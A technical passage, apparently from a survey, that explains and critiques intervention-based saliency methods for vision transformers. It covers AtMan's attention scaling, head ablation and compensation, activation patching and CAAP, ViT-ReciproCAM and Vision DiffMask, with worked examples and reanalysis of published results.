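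Arguably, nobody needs to understand how the explainer works if its answers are correct, and those answers can be checked against a definite standard. Covert and colleagues compared them with fully converged KernelSHAP values on 100 ImageNette images and found a correlation of nearly 0.8 for the target class and nearly 0.7 on average for the others. The original version of KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs per image to do as well, and the paired version needed about 40,000.

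That answers part of the objection. A correlation of 0.8 leaves about a third of the variation between patches unexplained, and the converged values also did better on the deletion test (0.589 against 0.691), so the error affects the quality of the maps. The correlation is also an average over ordinary test images, whereas people often want an explanation because a classifier has done something strange. An explainer that has learned where the evidence for "dog" usually lies may well miss the classifier's reliance on a watermark in one unusual picture. Checking that picture would mean running KernelSHAP on it for up to two hours, which the explainer was built to avoid.

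RISE, ViT-CX and TIS are less exposed to this problem. Their maps can be noisy and their masks may be badly chosen, but every value in the maps comes from running the classifier on altered versions of the image being explained. ViT Shapley instead predicts what masked runs of that image would have shown, without performing any, and its predictions are for the surrogate rather than the original classifier.

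In *Learning to Explain*, Barkan, Asher and colleagues (2023) combine advance training with tuning on each image. Their explainer also starts as a copy of the classifier, but it learns to hide as much of an image as possible while preserving the prediction, so its scores are not Shapley values. It first trains on just 1,000 images, one per ImageNet class, and then for up to 25 more steps on the image being explained. Each of these steps runs the original classifier on a masked version of that image, so the map reflects how the classifier responds to the masking.

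Barkan and colleagues tracked the quality of the maps by blacking out pixels in order of importance and recording when the predicted class changed. They kept the version of the explainer that scored best on these tests, even for a single image. Good results on the tests partly reflect that selection, so they are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the same results from a method that never used the tests.

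## Intervening on attention scores and attention heads

Leaving a token out removes everything its patch could contribute to the prediction. A milder intervention keeps the token in the sequence but lowers its attention scores, which set how strongly other tokens draw on it. Switching off a whole attention head shows how much the prediction depends on that head, but not which part of the image matters.

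### AtMan, step by step

AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", turns down the attention that one token receives and measures how much worse the model predicts its target. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *ATMAN*, built it for generative models that take an image and some text and write a continuation, not for image classifiers. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the unaltered input and record the cross-entropy $L$ of the target word, which is minus the logarithm of its probability.
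2. Pick a token $i$. In every head of every layer, multiply all the scores that other tokens (and token $i$ itself) give to token $i$ by $1 - f$. These scores form one column of the head's score table. With the standard setting of $f = 0.9$, they shrink to a tenth of their size.
3. Run the model again. The rise in cross-entropy is token $i$'s score on the map.
4. Restore the column and repeat for the next token.

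If $s_{ji}$ is the score that token $j$ gives to token $i$ before the softmax, the intervention and the resulting map value are

$$\tilde{s}_{ji} = (1-f)\,s_{ji} \;\text{ for every } j, \qquad A(i) = L_{\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}} - L_{\text{clean}}$$

In a text example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The clean cross-entropy is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.18. The word "burgers" gets the highest score in the prompt, 14.2.

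AtMan does not change the value vectors, which Deiseroth and colleagues argue lets it avoid the unfamiliar inputs created by painting over part of an image. It also needs no gradients, so it uses about as much memory as an ordinary forward pass. However, it needs one forward pass per token. Explaining a whole image took between one and three seconds in their setup, roughly ten times as long as a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines attention weights with gradients.

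The procedure does not require a generative model. On ViT-B/16 it would take 197 runs, one clean and one for each patch, with the target class in place of the target word. The maps would mean something slightly different from those for MAGMA, the main image-and-text model in the experiments. In MAGMA, a separate vision encoder first turns the picture into 144 tokens, and AtMan intervenes only in the language model that takes them as input, so its maps show which of these tokens the language model uses.

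### Scaling can raise a weight

Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero, which lowers a positive score but raises a negative one. Suppose one token in a head gives three others the scores 2, 1 and −3. The table shows how several rules change the attention weight of the first of these three tokens and, separately, that of the third.

| Treatment of one token's score | Weight of the token scoring 2 | Weight of the token scoring −3 |
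|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.73 | 0.005 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 (AtMan) | 0.31 | 0.068 |
| log 0.1 added | 0.21 | 0.0005 |
| Row's lowest score subtracted first, then multiplied by 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Set to minus infinity | 0 | 0 |

AtMan's rule is meant to suppress tokens, and it more than halves the first token's weight. But it makes the third token's weight about 14 times larger, because multiplying $s$ by $1-f$ multiplies $e^s$ by $e^{-fs}$, which is below 1 only if $s$ is positive.

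A deeper problem is that the sign of an attention score has no meaning of its own. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so scores of 2, 1 and −3 give exactly the same weights as −1, −2 and −6. But AtMan multiplies scores, which affects the two sets differently. Multiplying the 2 by 0.1 cuts the first token's weight from 0.73 to 0.31, while multiplying the −1 by 0.1 raises it to 0.87.

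Such shifts can easily arise in real models. Many transformers add a learned constant vector $b$ to every key, and

$$q_i \cdot (k_j + b) = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot b$$

The last term is the same for every token $j$, so it cancels in the softmax. Changing $b$ therefore has no effect on the predictions, but it can change the AtMan map. Two networks that compute the same function at every layer should arguably get the same explanation, but AtMan may give them different ones.

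Setting the score to minus infinity avoids both problems. Doing this in every layer is equivalent to leaving the token out, as explained earlier. Adding $\log 0.1$ to the score is a milder version, which multiplies the token's $e^s$ by 0.1 whatever the score's sign.

Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a token with a score of zero still receives attention, and they tried adding a logarithm instead of multiplying. Adding worked slightly better for suppressing single tokens but slightly worse for groups of similar tokens, so they kept multiplication. The `aleph_alpha_client` package from Aleph Alpha, the company behind AtMan, uses the additive rule by default. Its alternative is the subtract-then-multiply rule in the table, which can't raise a weight either. Anyone who reports "AtMan" results should therefore specify which rule they used.

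The paper also reports that masking tokens entirely gave worse maps than milder suppression. That isn't clear evidence against setting scores to minus infinity, because the paper describes the masking test as multiplying the scores of single tokens.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

An object usually covers many patches, and suppressing one may hardly affect the prediction, partly because of how attention redistributes weight. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how the softmax moves a removed token's weight mainly to the tokens with the highest remaining scores. If those tokens have values similar to the removed token's, the head's output barely changes.

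For example, suppose two panda tokens each have a score of 2 and a value of 5, and a background token has a score of 0 and a value of 1. The head's output is 4.75. Multiplying one panda token's score by 0.1 lowers the output only to 4.58, because the other panda token takes up most of the lost weight. Multiplying both panda tokens' scores by 0.1 lowers the output to 3.84, a drop more than five times as large.

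AtMan therefore suppresses each image token along with the tokens that resemble it. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ik}$ between the starting vectors of tokens $i$ and $k$, once, before the first layer. When token $i$ is under test, the scores for every token $k$ are multiplied by

$$1 - f c_{ik} \;\text{ if } c_{ik} \ge 0.7, \qquad 1 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Token $i$ has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its factor is 0.1. A token with a similarity of 0.8 gets a factor of 0.28, and one with a similarity of 0.69 is unchanged.

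Deiseroth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a photograph of a panda and the target word "panda". They compare suppressing one panda token alone, the same token with its similar neighbours, and an unrelated token with its own neighbours. This separates the effect of removing the panda's redundant evidence from that of suppressing more tokens. Across their test images, maps made from single tokens only occasionally hit the labelled object and often marked a token at its edge. Suppressing similar tokens together removed this edge effect in the examples they show and improved the average scores.

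The drawback is that a value on the map no longer belongs to one patch. If all the panda's patches resemble each other, they get nearly the same score, and the map can't show whether the model relied on the ears or the belly. Group size also varies, since a patch of sky may have 60 close neighbours and a patch showing an eye may have none. Testing the sky is then a much larger intervention than testing the eye, which could favour big uniform regions. Transformer Input Sampling avoids this kind of imbalance by hiding the same number of patches every time.

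### AtMan's image experiments

The main image test used 27,871 pictures from OpenImages, a collection with human-drawn object outlines. The model received each picture with the prompt "This is a picture of", and the target was the name of the labelled object. Precision was the share of the map's total score that fell inside the outline. Recall was the average score inside the outline after dividing the map by its highest value.

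On the 6-billion-parameter version of MAGMA, AtMan had a precision of 65.5%. Four gradient-based methods, including Grad-CAM and the method by Chefer and colleagues, scored between 55.2% and 60.5%. AtMan's recall was 15.7%, compared with 11.7% for the next best method with a reported figure.

The labelled objects covered 56% of the picture on average, so a uniform baseline map would have a precision of about 56% and a recall of 100%. AtMan's precision was about 10 points above this baseline, and Grad-CAM's was no higher than it. Recall was low mostly because the maps had a few sharp peaks.

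The comparison also favoured AtMan because Deiseroth and colleagues chose its $f$ and similarity threshold with a search on part of OpenImages, the dataset they then tested on, and did not tune the other methods. More importantly, the scores measure localization, so they can't establish whether the highlighted tokens caused the answer.

The experiment closest to an ordinary vision transformer used BLIP, another image-and-text model, and altered attention only inside its separate image encoder. AtMan's precision was 64.6%, against 59.7% for the method by Chefer and colleagues. This suggests that the approach can work where image tokens exchange information with each other, though BLIP generates text rather than choosing among fixed classes.

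### Switching off an attention head

AtMan acts on one token in all heads. Head ablation does the reverse and removes one head's contribution for all tokens. Li and colleagues set the head's whole table of attention weights to zero, so that its output is zero too, and run the rest of the vision transformer as usual. If $P$ is the list of class probabilities in the clean run and $P_{\ell,h}$ the list without head $h$ of layer $\ell$, two scores for the head are

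$$I^{\text{prob}}_{\ell,h} = P[y] - P_{\ell,h}[y], \qquad I^{\text{JSD}}_{\ell,h} = \text{JSD}(P \,\|\, P_{\ell,h})$$

where $y$ is the image's true class. To explain a particular prediction, one would use the target class instead.

They add two scores for the head's effect within its own layer. Let $z_0$ and $z_i$ be the attention step's output for CLS and for patch $i$, let $z'$ be the same outputs without the head, and let $D$ be the cosine distance. With $N$ patches,

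$$I^{\text{CLS}}_{\ell,h} = D(z_0, z'_0), \qquad I^{\text{patch}}_{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D(z_i, z'_i)$$

A large value means that the head strongly affects its layer's output, whether or not the prediction depends on it. For example, a head in the last block of ViT-B/16 can change every patch token drastically without affecting the prediction, because the classifier uses only the CLS token. Li and colleagues can also zero just part of the attention table, such as the attention among patches or between CLS and the patches, to see which part accounts for a head's effect.

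A head can be ablated in several ways, and the choice of replacement matters as much as it does for patches. In the earlier worked example, the head's weights for CLS and two patches are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and their values are 1, 2 and 5. Its normal output is about 3.9, and zeroing the weights makes it 0. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of language models, instead makes a head attend equally to all the tokens available to it, which here would give 2.67. This removes the head's ability to select but keeps an average of the content. A third method multiplies the weights on image tokens by 0.1 and then rescales the row to sum to 1, which moves attention onto CLS and gives 2.61. A head could therefore look essential when its weights are zeroed, even if the other two methods suggest it is dispensable.

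### From head scores to a picture

Ablating all the heads of ViT-B/16 one at a time gives 144 numbers, none of which refers to a place in the image. To get a map, one can use them to weight the heads' attention maps:

$$A(j) = \sum_{\ell,h} I_{\ell,h}\, \alpha^{\ell,h}_{\text{CLS},j}$$

where $\alpha^{\ell,h}_{\text{CLS},j}$ is the attention that CLS pays to patch $j$ in that head. Only the factor $I_{\ell,h}$ comes from an intervention. The formula then divides each head's effect among the patches according to attention weight, and nobody has tested that division by removing a patch.

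The division can easily go wrong. For example, a head may put 60% of its weight on a patch whose value vector is close to zero and 40% on a patch with a large value vector, so nearly all of its output comes from the second patch. The formula also counts only the attention from CLS, but heads in early layers may matter mainly because they pass information between patches. It also assumes that each token still represents its own patch and that the effects of separate heads can be added together.

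Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on both parts of the formula in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They studied models that answer questions about pictures, and found no significant correlation between a head's importance and how much it attends to the image. This gives some reason to weight heads by measured effect instead of averaging them all. They then ablated image tokens in groups to estimate each token's contribution, and compared these estimates with a weighted attention map. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the correlation was 0.70, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained, and many tokens with high attention weights did not matter.

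### Heads that make predictions worse

Some heads harm the model's performance. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) suppressed heads in the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, by scaling their image-token weights by 0.1. In a Chinese version of CLIP with 144 heads, suppressing the single most harmful head raised average recall in a search task from 79.9% to 81.1%. This figure is somewhat inflated because it is the best of 144 tries on the same data. But suppressing all the individually harmful heads together raised recall on a separate test set from 81.1% to 82.6%.

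Lin and colleagues then looked for good combinations of heads to suppress. Suppressing them raised the Base-size CLIP model's accuracy on ImageNet from 68.1% to 69.2% without changing its weights. On another benchmark, the share of searches that put the right image first rose from 74.8% to 77.4% for natural images, but fell from 17.1% to 14.6% for pictures of things like computer code and formulas. Whether a head is harmful therefore depends on the task and the images.

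*V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) labels attention heads by their effect on visual question answering. It replaces a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer, then measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. Positive heads are those whose replacement lowers this probability most on questions the model originally answered correctly. Negative heads are those whose replacement raises it most on questions the model originally got wrong. The table gives average accuracy on the 12,647 yes-or-no style questions used for the analysis.

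| | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All heads intact | 84.7% | 87.0% |
| Ten positive heads removed | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| Ten negative heads removed | 88.5% | 90.9% |
| Ten random heads removed | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| Positive heads strengthened, negative heads weakened | 89.5% | 91.7% |

Removing the random heads changed almost nothing, which makes them a useful control. The gains come partly from choosing and testing heads on the same questions. On POPE, a different benchmark, the heads chosen this way improved LLaVA's accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.8 percentage points.

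The definition of a negative head is also a bit too broad. If a model gets a two-way question wrong, it gave the correct answer a probability below one half, so any damage that makes it less certain will raise that probability. However, removing the negative heads also improved overall accuracy, which uncertainty alone wouldn't do.

Positive heads tended to differ between questions about objects, their attributes and their relations, while negative heads recurred across all three. Wang and colleagues describe the two groups as mutually exclusive, but they list head 11 of layer 0 in LLaVA as positive for objects and negative for relations. A saliency method that gave each head one fixed weight would be wrong about this head for at least one of those two question types.

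An average over the other heads has a reasonable magnitude for a replacement, but it isn't obviously neutral, because the same position in two heads' outputs need not mean the same thing. Each head has its own value matrix, and the layer multiplies each head's output by a different part of its final matrix.

### Compensation between heads

The effect of removing one head understates its role if other heads make up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads of Pythia-1B, a language model, on a million tokens of text. The measurement compares two quantities. One is the head's direct effect, the amount its output adds straight to the logit of the correct next token. The other is the change in the logit when the head is replaced and everything after it runs again:

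$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} + \text{direct effect}$$

Without compensation, removing a head that adds 2 to the logit would lower the logit by 2. If the logit falls by only 0.5, later parts of the model have made up the other 1.5. Many heads in the later layers showed this kind of compensation, though it was incomplete and varied from token to token.

When a head is removed, later heads that normally counteract it can compensate by counteracting it less, so compensation doesn't require a backup head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) removed the three heads in GPT-2 Small that do most to copy the correct name to the output in sentences where the model has to supply one. Two later heads normally lower that name's logit. With less copying to suppress, they lowered it less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Heads that look harmful in an ablation may similarly be holding back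 a prediction that would otherwise be too strong.

The same problem seems to affect models that process images. When Kim and colleagues ablated single heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, no head accounted for more than 5% of the logit difference in 80% of cases. They therefore removed many random groups of heads and fitted a regression, much as KernelSHAP does with patches:

$$\hat\pi(x) = \sum_{h} \theta_h x_h + b$$

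Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, $\hat\pi$ is the predicted logit on a scale from 0 (all ablated) to 1 (all intact), and $\theta_h$ is the head's estimated contribution.

In all ten models they tested, the regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average. This weakens the case for compensation, because an additive formula would fit poorly if heads constantly compensated for one another. The small single-head effects may arise partly because the work is spread over many heads. Still, the heads were clearly redundant, since far more had to be removed to bring the logit below 20% of its range than had to be kept to hold it above 80%.

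There is less evidence for plain vision transformers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) zeroed attention heads one at a time in a model that locates signals in audio spectrograms. Removing a head from the first three layers raised the error by 0.11% on average, compared with 0.34% for layer 6. Bahador suggests that the early effects may be small because other heads compensate, or because the early heads respond to features that matter little for the task. Ablating single heads can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the early heads in groups could.

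## Replacing or masking hidden states

Other methods change the tokens themselves partway through the network, rather than the attention scores or heads that control how much tokens draw on one another. By then a token holds more than the content of its own patch, so these interventions can detect evidence that painting over pixels misses, but the results are harder to interpret as a map of the image.

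### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying hidden states from one run of a model into another. ("Patching" here means overwriting and has nothing to do with image patches.) It needs two inputs that lead to different answers, such as a photograph of a dog and the same photograph with the dog blurred out. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) lists the usual steps for a model that handles images and text:

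1. Run the model on the clean input, store the activation of interest, and record the difference between the logits of the two answers.
2. Run the model on the corrupted input, but overwrite the same activation with the stored one.
3. Measure how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value.

If $s$ is the input that supplies the states and $t$ the one that receives them, the intervention on a set of tokens $S$ at layer $\ell$ is

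$$do\big(h_i^\ell(t) = h_i^\ell(s)\big) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

The replacement is a state that the model produced from a whole input, unlike black pixels or a zero vector. Each copied vector is therefore of a kind that the later layers normally receive, even if its combination with the other tokens is unusual.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) swaps activations in both directions between two runs of a model. In one run, the model answers from the picture and calls a strawberry blue, while in the other it answers from general knowledge and calls it red. The paper measures how far each swap moves the prediction and how often it changes the top answer.

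The result can depend on which tokens are copied. In nine image-and-text models, *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) found that copying only the last token left 90% to 98% of outputs unchanged, while copying the full sequence gave very different results. Someone who had tried only the last token might have concluded that the layer hardly mattered. Copying the text tokens alone flipped at most 2% of answers, but in the three larger versions tested, copying the image tokens alone reproduced the effect of copying the full sequence.

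Testing every token at every layer takes many runs. A gradient approximation takes much less computation, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between its results and those of actual patching in one robot-control model.

### CAAP, step by step

Izadi and colleagues turn activation patching into a saliency method called Causal Attribution via Activation Patching (CAAP). The image being explained supplies the hidden states, and a blank white image receives them. For ViT-B/16, the procedure is:

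1. Run the model on the image and on the blank image, and store all the hidden states from both runs.
2. Pick a patch and take the 3 by 3 block of patches centred on it.
3. In the blank image's run, overwrite those nine tokens with the image's states at every layer from the first to the eighth. The cut-off is two thirds of the depth, rounded up, so it would be layer 16 in a 24-layer model.
4. Let the CLS token pass through all the layers, attending to this mixture of image and blank tokens. From the ninth layer on, update the nine copied tokens as well.
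5. Record the target-class score as the value of the centre patch.
6. Repeat for all 196 patches.

If $c^*(p_i)$ is the mixed set of states for patch $p_i$, the value on the map is $A(p_i) = f(c^*(p_i))_y$.

In the published algorithm, the other 187 tokens never update and keep their values from the blank run up to the last layer. In ordinary activation patching, they would pick up information from the nine copied tokens and could pass it on to CLS. CAAP prevents this, so its score measures only what CLS gets directly from the nine positions. This is a sensible choice for a saliency map because the evidence can't spread to other positions during the test. But the measured effect is narrower than the one in the paper's own definition of activation patching, in which all the remaining activations are computed as usual.

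The 3 by 3 blocks also overlap. Two neighbouring patches share six of their nine tokens, so a strong token raises the scores all around it, and the highest point on the map may be one patch away from the evidence. A corner patch has only three neighbours, so unless the method compensates, its score comes from four tokens instead of nine, which biases the map against the edges of the image.

### One CLS token for each patch

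Running the model 196 times is slow, so Izadi and colleagues also describe a version that needs one run on the image and one combined run. The combined run contains both sets of stored states and 196 CLS tokens, one for each patch. An attention mask lets CLS token $i$ attend to the image's states in the block around patch $i$ and to blank states everywhere else. The CLS tokens cannot attend to one another. Each CLS token produces its own class score, and these scores form the map.

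Izadi and colleagues state that running the 196 CLS tokens together gives the same map as running them separately, with no approximation. This is correct up to the cut-off layer, because everything a CLS token reads in those layers comes from storage.

The two descriptions differ after the cut-off. The step-by-step algorithm updates the nine copied tokens in their new, mostly blank surroundings, while the single-run version passes only the CLS tokens through the remaining layers. To match the step-by-step algorithm exactly, the single-run version would need a separate copy of each image token for every block that contains it, because the token would be updated differently in each. Its description includes no such copies, and a 14 by 14 grid would require 1,600 of them.

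If the CLS tokens read the image's own late states instead, the map would include the late mixing that the cut-off is supposed to keep out, and the cut-off would have no effect on the map. But it did have an effect when Izadi and colleagues varied it, so their code for that experiment must have handled the late layers in some other way. Anyone reimplementing CAAP should settle this point first and compare the fast version with the slow one on a few images.

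An appendix describes a further, approximate shortcut. Most of the computation in the combined run is attention between the CLS tokens and the blank tokens, which hardly changes from patch to patch. The shortcut uses the blank run to precompute the blank tokens' share of the softmax denominator and the unweighted average of their value vectors. For each patch, it then only has to compute attention to the copied tokens.

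By the appendix's estimate, this shortcut reduces the computation from about $N^3$ operations to about $N$, where $N$ is the number of patches. The $N^3$ figure is for a full rerun for each patch, with every token attending to every other. But since the blank tokens never update in CAAP, the number of operations without the shortcut should already be closer to $N^2$.

On four large models, the shortcut changed insertion minus deletion by at most 1.1 points, within the reported uncertainty of about 2 points. The localization scores are a weaker check because the full version's pointing-game results (77.78%, 74.07%, 37.04% and 85.19%) are all multiples of 1/27, which suggests a sample of only 27 images.

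### Blank image, neighbourhood and depth

Izadi and colleagues varied three settings on CLIP-L/14 and then on three other large models. One was the blank image, which they filled with black, white, the dataset's mean colour, random noise or blurred noise. All five fills gave similar deletion and insertion scores, with modest differences in the pointing game. This is reassuring because the choice of fill can strongly affect pixel-level methods.

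Copying a single token did worse on both faithfulness and localization than copying a cross of five tokens, a 3 by 3 block or a 5 by 5 block. One token among 195 blank ones often transfers too little evidence to change the prediction.

To test the effect of depth, they copied states from the first layer up to a cut-off layer and varied the cut-off. Scores were best when the cut-off was at an intermediate depth. Deletion scores depended more on the cut-off than insertion scores, which were stable across a broad middle range.

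They explain this with the gap, described earlier, between a patch's attention to its own object and its attention to the rest of the image. For a patch $i$ on an object whose patches form the set $O$, the gap is

$$\mathbb{E}_{j \in O}[\alpha_{ij}] - \mathbb{E}_{j \notin O}[\alpha_{ij}]$$

The effect peaked around the middle layers in all four models. One interpretation is that copying hidden states from the early layers transfers mostly simple features, while copying them from the late layers transfers information about the whole scene. Attention weights are only indirect evidence for this interpretation, because they don't show what the value vectors contain.

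These experiments used the same fixed sample of ImageNet images as the comparison with other methods. This gave CAAP's default settings some advantage in that comparison, but probably a small one, since several alternative settings did about as well.

### Copying states or inserting pixels

To check whether hidden states are needed at all, Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with two pixel-level versions that use the same 3 by 3 blocks. One pastes the block's pixels into a blank image and records the score. The other removes the block from the full image.

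| | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Insertion minus deletion (points)** | | | | |
| Paste pixels into a blank image | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
| Remove pixels from the full image | 10.9 | 12.0 | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |
| **Pointing game (%)** | | | | |
| Paste pixels into a blank image | 61.7 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 62.5 |
| Remove pixels from the full image | 46.1 | 58.6 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
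| CAAP | 73.4 | 74.2 | 41.4 | 82.8 |

The first row of numbers is the published insertion scores minus the published deletion scores. The paper prints smaller differences for this method (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2), so the two sets can't both be right. If the separate scores are correct, CAAP leads pasted pixels by about 2 points on DeiT3-L/16, not 11. CAAP is ahead on all four models either way, but the hidden states may add very little on DeiT3-L/16 by this measure.

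Removing pixels did worst on every transformer, but on four convolutional networks it clearly beat pasting pixels and came within about 2 points of CAAP. Izadi and colleagues suggest that transformers cope better with unusual inputs, which would help insertion. The redundancy described earlier may be another reason, because it makes the effects of removal small.

### What a CAAP score measures

A CAAP score is an insertion effect plus a constant, the blank image's own score. Subtracting that constant would not change the ranking of patches. Like other insertion effects, the score can't show much evidence against a class, because the blank image's probability is usually close to zero and has little room to fall.

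Copying hidden states reduces one weakness of insertion. In the earlier example of a model that needs both of a cat's ears, inserting the pixels of one ear has no effect. But if the hidden state of the left ear's token already contains information about the right ear, copying that hidden state alone may raise the "cat" score.

The drawback is that the map credits a position with all the information in its token, including information from other positions. Suppose a model recognises dogs only by their heads, and by layer 8 attention has spread this evidence to the tokens on the dog's flank. Neither removing the flank's pixels from the photograph nor pasting them into a blank image would change the "dog" score, but copying the flank's tokens could still produce a high one. The map would then cover the whole dog, which would help it in localization tests even though the flank contributed nothing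 to the prediction.

A high CAAP score therefore means that evidence for the class is available to the CLS token at that position, though the evidence may have originated at another position.

### The same square with two different counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* tests this directly on a ViT-B/32 that Huang and Chang fine-tuned to count black shapes on an empty grid. The model has 12 layers and counted perfectly. One image contained a small square, A, and a rectangle, B, and a second contained only A. Huang and Chang copied hidden states from one run into the other at a single layer, then let the rest of the model run as usual.

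| Tokens copied | From the two-object run into the one-object run | From the one-object run into the two-object run | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's position | Count rises from 1 to 2 | Count falls from 2 to 1 | Early |
| A's position | Count rises from 1 to 2 | Count falls from 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS | Count rises from 1 to 2 | Count falls from 2 to 1 | Final |

The result for B's position in the early layers is expected, since copying those tokens adds or removes an object. The result for A is more important because it shows that, by the middle layers, A's token carries information about whether B is present. The pixels at A's position are the same in both images, yet replacing A's token with the one from the other run changes the count.

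Further tests showed that this information is imprecise. Copying the rectangle's token from an image with three objects into an image with only the rectangle raised the count from 1 to 2 at the eighth and ninth layers, but never to 3. With four objects in the source image, the count again rose to 2, at the seventh to ninth layers. CAAP's cut-off in a 12-layer model is the eighth layer, so its default range includes layers where object tokens hold information from elsewhere in the image.

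Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token. In the middle layers, probes on object tokens did poorly, even though copying those tokens changed the prediction. In the final layers, they predicted the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the tokens no longer had an effect. Probes on CLS tokens exceeded 90% accuracy by the middle layers, well before the layers where copying CLS changed the prediction. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into CLS at that stage, which would overwrite whatever they had copied.

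Counting may exaggerate the problem for saliency maps because no single patch can contain the answer, whereas an ordinary classifier can often recognise an animal from one region. The results also come from one small model and 20 pairs of images. But they show that a token halfway through a vision transformer can affect the output through information that isn't in its patch.

### Registers in the background

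Some large vision transformers also store information about the whole image in background tokens. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found that a small share of patch tokens, mostly in uniform areas such as sky, have far larger norms (vector lengths) than the rest. Classifiers trained on one of these high-norm tokens identify the image's class better than classifiers trained on an ordinary patch token, but the high-norm tokens retain less about their own position and pixels. The model appears to reuse patches that carry little information as storage. Training it with registers, a few extra tokens that belong to no patch, gives it somewhere else to store this information and removes the unusually large norms from the patch tokens.

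If CAAP copied such a token into a blank image, an empty patch of sky could get a high score for "dog". The score would correctly reflect the information in the hidden state, but it would be misleading about what that part of the photograph shows. Pasting the sky's pixels into a blank image could not produce this error.

Darcet and colleagues found these tokens in several model families, including DINOv2. DINOv2-L/14 is the only model in the table above on which pasted pixels beat CAAP in the pointing game, with 67 hits to 53 out of 128 images. This could happen if stored information pulled the highest point into the background, but the gap is small enough to be partly chance. Darcet and colleagues found similar tokens in DeiT3, yet CAAP hit the object in 83% of images on DeiT3-L/16. DINOv2 also exists in a version trained with registers, so running CAAP on both versions would be a good test.

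For a single image, one can check this with less compute by comparing both maps. If a position has a high CAAP score but its pixels have no effect when inserted into a blank image, the score probably reflects information from elsewhere in the image or an interaction with other patches.

### ViT-ReciproCAM: masking the last block

CAAP stops copying at two thirds of the depth to limit this kind of mixing. *ViT-ReciproCAM* (Byun and Lee, 2023) intervenes later, in the last block. It adapts a technique for convolutional networks from *Recipro-CAM* (Byun and Lee, 2022).

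The method runs the image once up to the first layer normalisation of the last block. For each patch, it multiplies the normalised tokens by a mask that keeps CLS and a 3 by 3 square of patches centred on that patch, with the most weight on the centre, and sets all other tokens to zero. The rest of the model runs on each masked version, and the probability of the target class becomes the patch's score. Only the last block has to run 196 times, and the whole procedure took 88 milliseconds per image on DeiT-Base.

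The position of the mask matters. It sits between the normalization and the attention step, so the skip connection carries every token's full hidden state around it:

$$z'_{12} = z_{11} + \text{MSA}\big(M_i \odot \text{LN}(z_{11})\big)$$

The CLS token therefore keeps everything it received in the first 11 blocks, so the map shows only how the prediction varies with what the token receives in the last attention step.

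How much that reveals depends on the model. In the counting model, changing object tokens in the final layers had no effect because the CLS token already contained the answer. In a classifier that behaved the same way, all 196 scores would be nearly equal. ViT-ReciproCAM rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so it would produce a full-contrast map even if they ranged only from 0.991 to 0.993.

The zeroed tokens still receive attention. If their attention scores are 0, the nine kept tokens each need a score of about 3 to match the combined weight of the 187 zeroed ones.

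Byun and Lee measured quality with ADCC, which combines how much confidence the model loses when given only the highlighted areas, how stable the map is when recomputed from those areas, and how much of the image it covers. On DeiT-Base, using a 3 by 3 block of tokens instead of a single token raised the score from 59.0 to 69.1. A block also worked better in CAAP's experiments. Moving the mask to the output of the previous transformer block, so that it also affects the skip connection, lowered the score by 1.9 to 4.5 points across three model sizes.

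With single tokens, zeroing the CLS token along with the rest raised the score by 8.0 points on DeiT-Base but lowered it by 10.6 on DeiT-Small. With 3 by 3 blocks, it changed the score by less than one point on all three models. The larger block seems to make the method less sensitive to such details.

### Vision DiffMask: gates that read hidden states

*VISION DIFFMASK* (Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the hidden states to compute a mask but applies it to the input, so it avoids crediting a position for information its token absorbed from other positions. The method adds a small network called a gate at each layer, plus two for the patch embeddings, for a total of 14 in a 12-layer model. For each patch, every gate takes the patch's starting vector and its current hidden state and outputs a number between 0 (hide) and 1 (keep). The product of the 14 numbers is the patch's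 mask value $z_i$. Any one gate can therefore remove a patch, and 14 gates that each output 0.95 give a mask value of only 0.49.

The mask then mixes each input patch $x_i$ with a replacement vector $b$:

$$\hat{x}_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\, b$$

Training adjusts the gates and $b$ together, while the classifier stays fixed. The aim is to hide as many patches as possible while keeping the KL divergence between the original and masked predictions below a margin, initially set to 0.1. Because training preserves all the class probabilities, the map covers all the objects that affect the prediction rather than explaining a single target class.

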